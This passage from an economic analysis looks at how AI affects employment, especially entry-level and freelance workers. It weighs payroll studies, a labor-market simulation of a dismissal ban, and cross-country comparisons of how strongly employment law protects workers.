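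DBS might have managed the same reduction without cutting temporary staff. If 8% of its roughly 32,000 permanent employees left each year, as in the illustrative firm, it would lose more than 7,500 of them in three years, nearly twice the planned cut. But it could not choose who left. Letting temporary contracts expire gives the bank that choice, and the people who lose their jobs are those who already had less security.

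Freelancers are even easier to drop. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracked what thousands of companies spent on online freelance marketplaces and AI providers between 2021 and 2025, and found that companies were replacing freelance labor with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study that found a sharp drop in demand for writing and translation, but a 24% rise in demand for machine learning programming. These findings don't prove that freelancers lost work because they lacked protection, since online marketplaces mostly sell short, self-contained tasks, which suit AI unusually well.

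### A simulated ban on dismissals

A simulation can compare the same labor market with and without dismissals, which is impossible in a real country. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates 300 people and 25 firms, with AI systems applying for jobs alongside humans. In the model, "hiring" an AI system is equivalent to buying software, since either way a machine fills a post at a fixed cost per period.

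In each period of Fofanah's model, some workers leave their jobs, firms decide whether to open or close posts, and then people and AI systems apply. People find openings slowly and apply once to each one they find, whereas every unplaced AI system applies to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. A firm may also replace a person with an AI system if the wages it would save over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal. In the main version, AI costs 70% of a human wage, so the saving is 0.3 × 12, or 3.6 periods' wages. Dismissal costs only 2.0, so firms replace people. To simulate a ban on dismissals, Fofanah raises that cost to 8.0, which no firm would pay.

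The figures below are the numbers of people who lose employment, compared with runs of the same market without AI. An elasticity of 2.0 means that sales rise by about 2% when the price falls by 1%.

| Response of demand to price | Dismissals allowed | Dismissals banned | Jobs saved by the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main version (elasticity 2.0) | 12.2 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Weaker response (elasticity 1.5) | 21.6 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

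When demand responds strongly to price, cheap AI lets firms sell more, and some of the new jobs go to people. When demand responds little, firms grow less, and a ban on dismissals prevents only 40% of the loss, compared with 59% in the main version. At a demand elasticity of 8.0, almost nobody loses out even if firms can dismiss workers.

Fofanah also varies the cost of AI. If AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody, yet 27.7 fewer people have jobs than without AI. Firms save no money that they could use to expand, and the AI systems still fill many openings because they apply for all of them. A ban on dismissals would change nothing in that case. The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI applies for every opening, since few real employers would buy software that cost as much as the person it replaced.

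The ban helps some job seekers as well as existing employees. When dismissals are allowed in the main version, firms dismiss about 22 people, and all but about four of them have jobs again by the end. But allowing dismissals reduces total employment by 7.2 jobs, so roughly three of the people who lose out were never dismissed. They were job seekers competing with dismissed workers for openings.

A real employer might hesitate to hire someone it could not later let go, which is a reason to expect the opposite result, but firms in the model ignore the cost of dismissal when they decide whether to open a post. The model also holds wages fixed and does not distinguish entrants from experienced workers. Fofanah calls the parameters stylized and says the results show a mechanism and "put no numbers on real markets".

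### AI and entry-level hiring

The largest body of evidence on entrants comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its monthly records from January 2021 to June 2026 for firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into fifths by how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

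Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring. Departures also fell, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly delegate tasks to AI. Where people mainly use AI for assistance, young workers' employment held steady or grew, which suggests that AI agents will hurt entrants' job prospects more than AI assistants have.

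The finding is weaker than the 19% suggests. Young workers' employment fell by 18 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap drops to 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which could be chance. However, AI may affect educated occupations because of the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for graduates removes part of the real effect. Exposed and other occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT, so such gaps can open without generative AI, although that one had roughly closed by November 2022. The gap since then is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

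Studies of individual firms provide stronger evidence of causation. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised for people to build generative AI into the business. Senior employment at these firms then hardly changed, while junior employment fell sharply, mostly because the firms hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left. Firms that advertise for such staff may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot largely avoids this problem and finds the same pattern.

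A survey of managers also suggests that the junior jobs most at risk are the simple ones. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee when the tasks were more complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

Some of the same losses would have happened without AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 in US employment records. In the industries most exposed to AI, employment of young workers fell 16% by the end of 2025, relative to the older group and to other industries. Applying the same classification to earlier recessions and their aftermath, they found relative losses of 15% after 2001 and 18% after 2008, though in those periods, unlike now, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too. In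 a separate household survey, the recent gap was 12%, but it shrank to 2% when Meng and Chen gave every occupation in every state equal weight.

Several European studies found little or no effect. In Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used records of all private-sector jobs up to February 2026. They found no clear relative decline among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, though they did see some decline in particular jobs such as software development. Their estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. Norwegians use AI more than people in almost any other country, so slow adoption probably doesn't explain the result. In Germany, Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, found no meaningful displacement on average, but their data stop in 2023.

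### 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the US labor market, and RAISE US, a group that a former commerce secretary co-founded, attributes a shortfall in white-collar jobs to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*.

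The size of the estimated shortfall depends on the growth trend used to calculate it. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* instead extends the faster growth of 2015 to 2019, at 1.9% a year, and finds a shortfall twice as large for a broadly similar group of industries. Including the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 in the trend would change the estimate again. Neither calculation shows why the jobs are missing.

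The report itself names higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Guy Berger, the institute's director of economic research, told S&P Global (2025) a year earlier that there was some evidence of AI reducing entry-level jobs, but that the aggregate effect was unclear. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with links to unions, blames a low hiring rate across all industries. It argues that if AI were the cause, the weakness would be concentrated where young graduates usually work. The information industry, which AI affects most, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

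Young workers can account for only part of the missing jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If they would normally hold a tenth of the 33.4 million white-collar jobs on the trend line, a 19% shortfall among them would come to about 630,000 jobs, or about 40% of the 1.5 million. This is a high estimate of AI's effect, because it applies the shortfall to every young white-collar worker and attributes all of it to AI. Most of the missing jobs would therefore have gone to people over 25, who show no gap between exposed and other occupations in the ADP data.

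The report's evidence on entry-level jobs is modest. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

### Does protection cause the entrants' loss?

If protecting existing employees were the main cause of young people's losses, those losses should be larger where dismissal is harder. The available studies do not show this pattern.

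| Country | Dismissal | Young workers in exposed jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Easy | 19% shortfall by June 2026 |
| Denmark | Relatively cheap | Decline, but no larger at workplaces that adopted chatbots |
| Finland | Moderately difficult | No comparable decline |
| Norway | Difficult | No clear decline by February 2026 |
| Sweden | Difficult, and the last hired usually go first | 5.5% shortfall by early 2025 |

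The Swedish figure comes from Lodefalk and colleagues, who used monthly payroll reports on the entire workforce to compare more and less exposed jobs within the same employers. They found no effect on workers aged 31 to 49. Among young workers, departures changed about a quarter as much as hires. Finnish researchers used a similar design and found no such decline. The Swedish result barely changed when Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their data to match Finland's mix of industries and jobs. The Danish result comes from Humlum and Vestergaard, whose work Hernæs and Kostøl summarize.

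The table is inconclusive because the studies cover different years and measure exposure differently. But the country with the weakest protection has the largest shortfall, and the four Nordic countries differ in ways that dismissal law doesn't explain.

South Korea fits the argument better. Its law makes layoffs difficult, and its leading technology companies have largely stopped recruiting new software engineers in annual cohorts, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Postings in the IT sector fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for entry-level jobs. South Korea's central bank blames pay that changes slowly and employers' preference for experienced staff, which together shift the adjustment onto new entrants. It is hard to tell how much of the fall in postings is due to AI.

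The best support for the argument comes from Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries, described in King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). After ChatGPT's release, postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, and they fell further in countries with stricter employment protection. The researchers think this is probably because firms are reluctant to hire someone they cannot easily dismiss when they are unsure whether AI will soon do the job. Fofanah's simulation leaves out this reluctance.

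Job postings are an imperfect measure of AI's effect, though. In Sweden, postings for the most exposed occupations fell by about 12% relative to others after the central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, with no clear further fall after ChatGPT appeared that November. Higher interest rates may also have affected countries with strict dismissal law differently, and the 39-country study found smaller declines where digital infrastructure was better, so dismissal law is not the only national difference involved.

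Comparisons within the United States hold national conditions constant. Meng and Chen divided states by whether they have "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by forbidding contracts that require workers to pay union fees. Young workers' relative loss was about 15% in both groups. When Meng and Chen divided industries within states by union membership, the loss was 20% in the more unionized group and 15% in the less unionized group. This difference is in the predicted direction and unlikely to be due to chance. But they chose this comparison after seeing their main results, and they warn that it cannot show that union bargaining was the cause. The dividing line was only 4.9% membership, so most workers in the more unionized group probably had no union contract.

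Löthman, one of the Swedish researchers, suggested in an interview with Jobylon, a recruitment software company, that Sweden's last-in, first-out dismissal rule could also make a general fall in demand affect mainly young workers. If that were the main way they were affected, many more of them should have left their jobs. Departures changed little, which suggests that employers mostly hired fewer young workers.

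There is no direct test yet. None of these studies compares hiring at firms with a no-layoff commitment to hiring at similar firms without one as both adopt AI.

Even employers that are free to lay off staff have good reasons to cut hiring first. They avoid severance pay, keep the people who know their customers, and can start hiring again if the AI performs poorly. Cutting hiring is also enough when a firm needs only slightly fewer people. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% overall. Few of those employers had more staff than they needed, so a ban on layoffs would have prevented few job losses.

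Protection matters more when automation removes more jobs than a firm can absorb. If AI agents took over half of the claims work within a year, the illustrative firm would still have 680 surplus handlers after allowing for departures and filling suitable vacancies. An American insurer could dismiss them and keep hiring trainees for other departments. An insurer that had promised no layoffs would have to keep paying them, and it might stop hiring altogether to save money. Entrants would then fare worse at the insurer with the no-layoff promise, unless the dismissed handlers took most of the openings at the American insurer.
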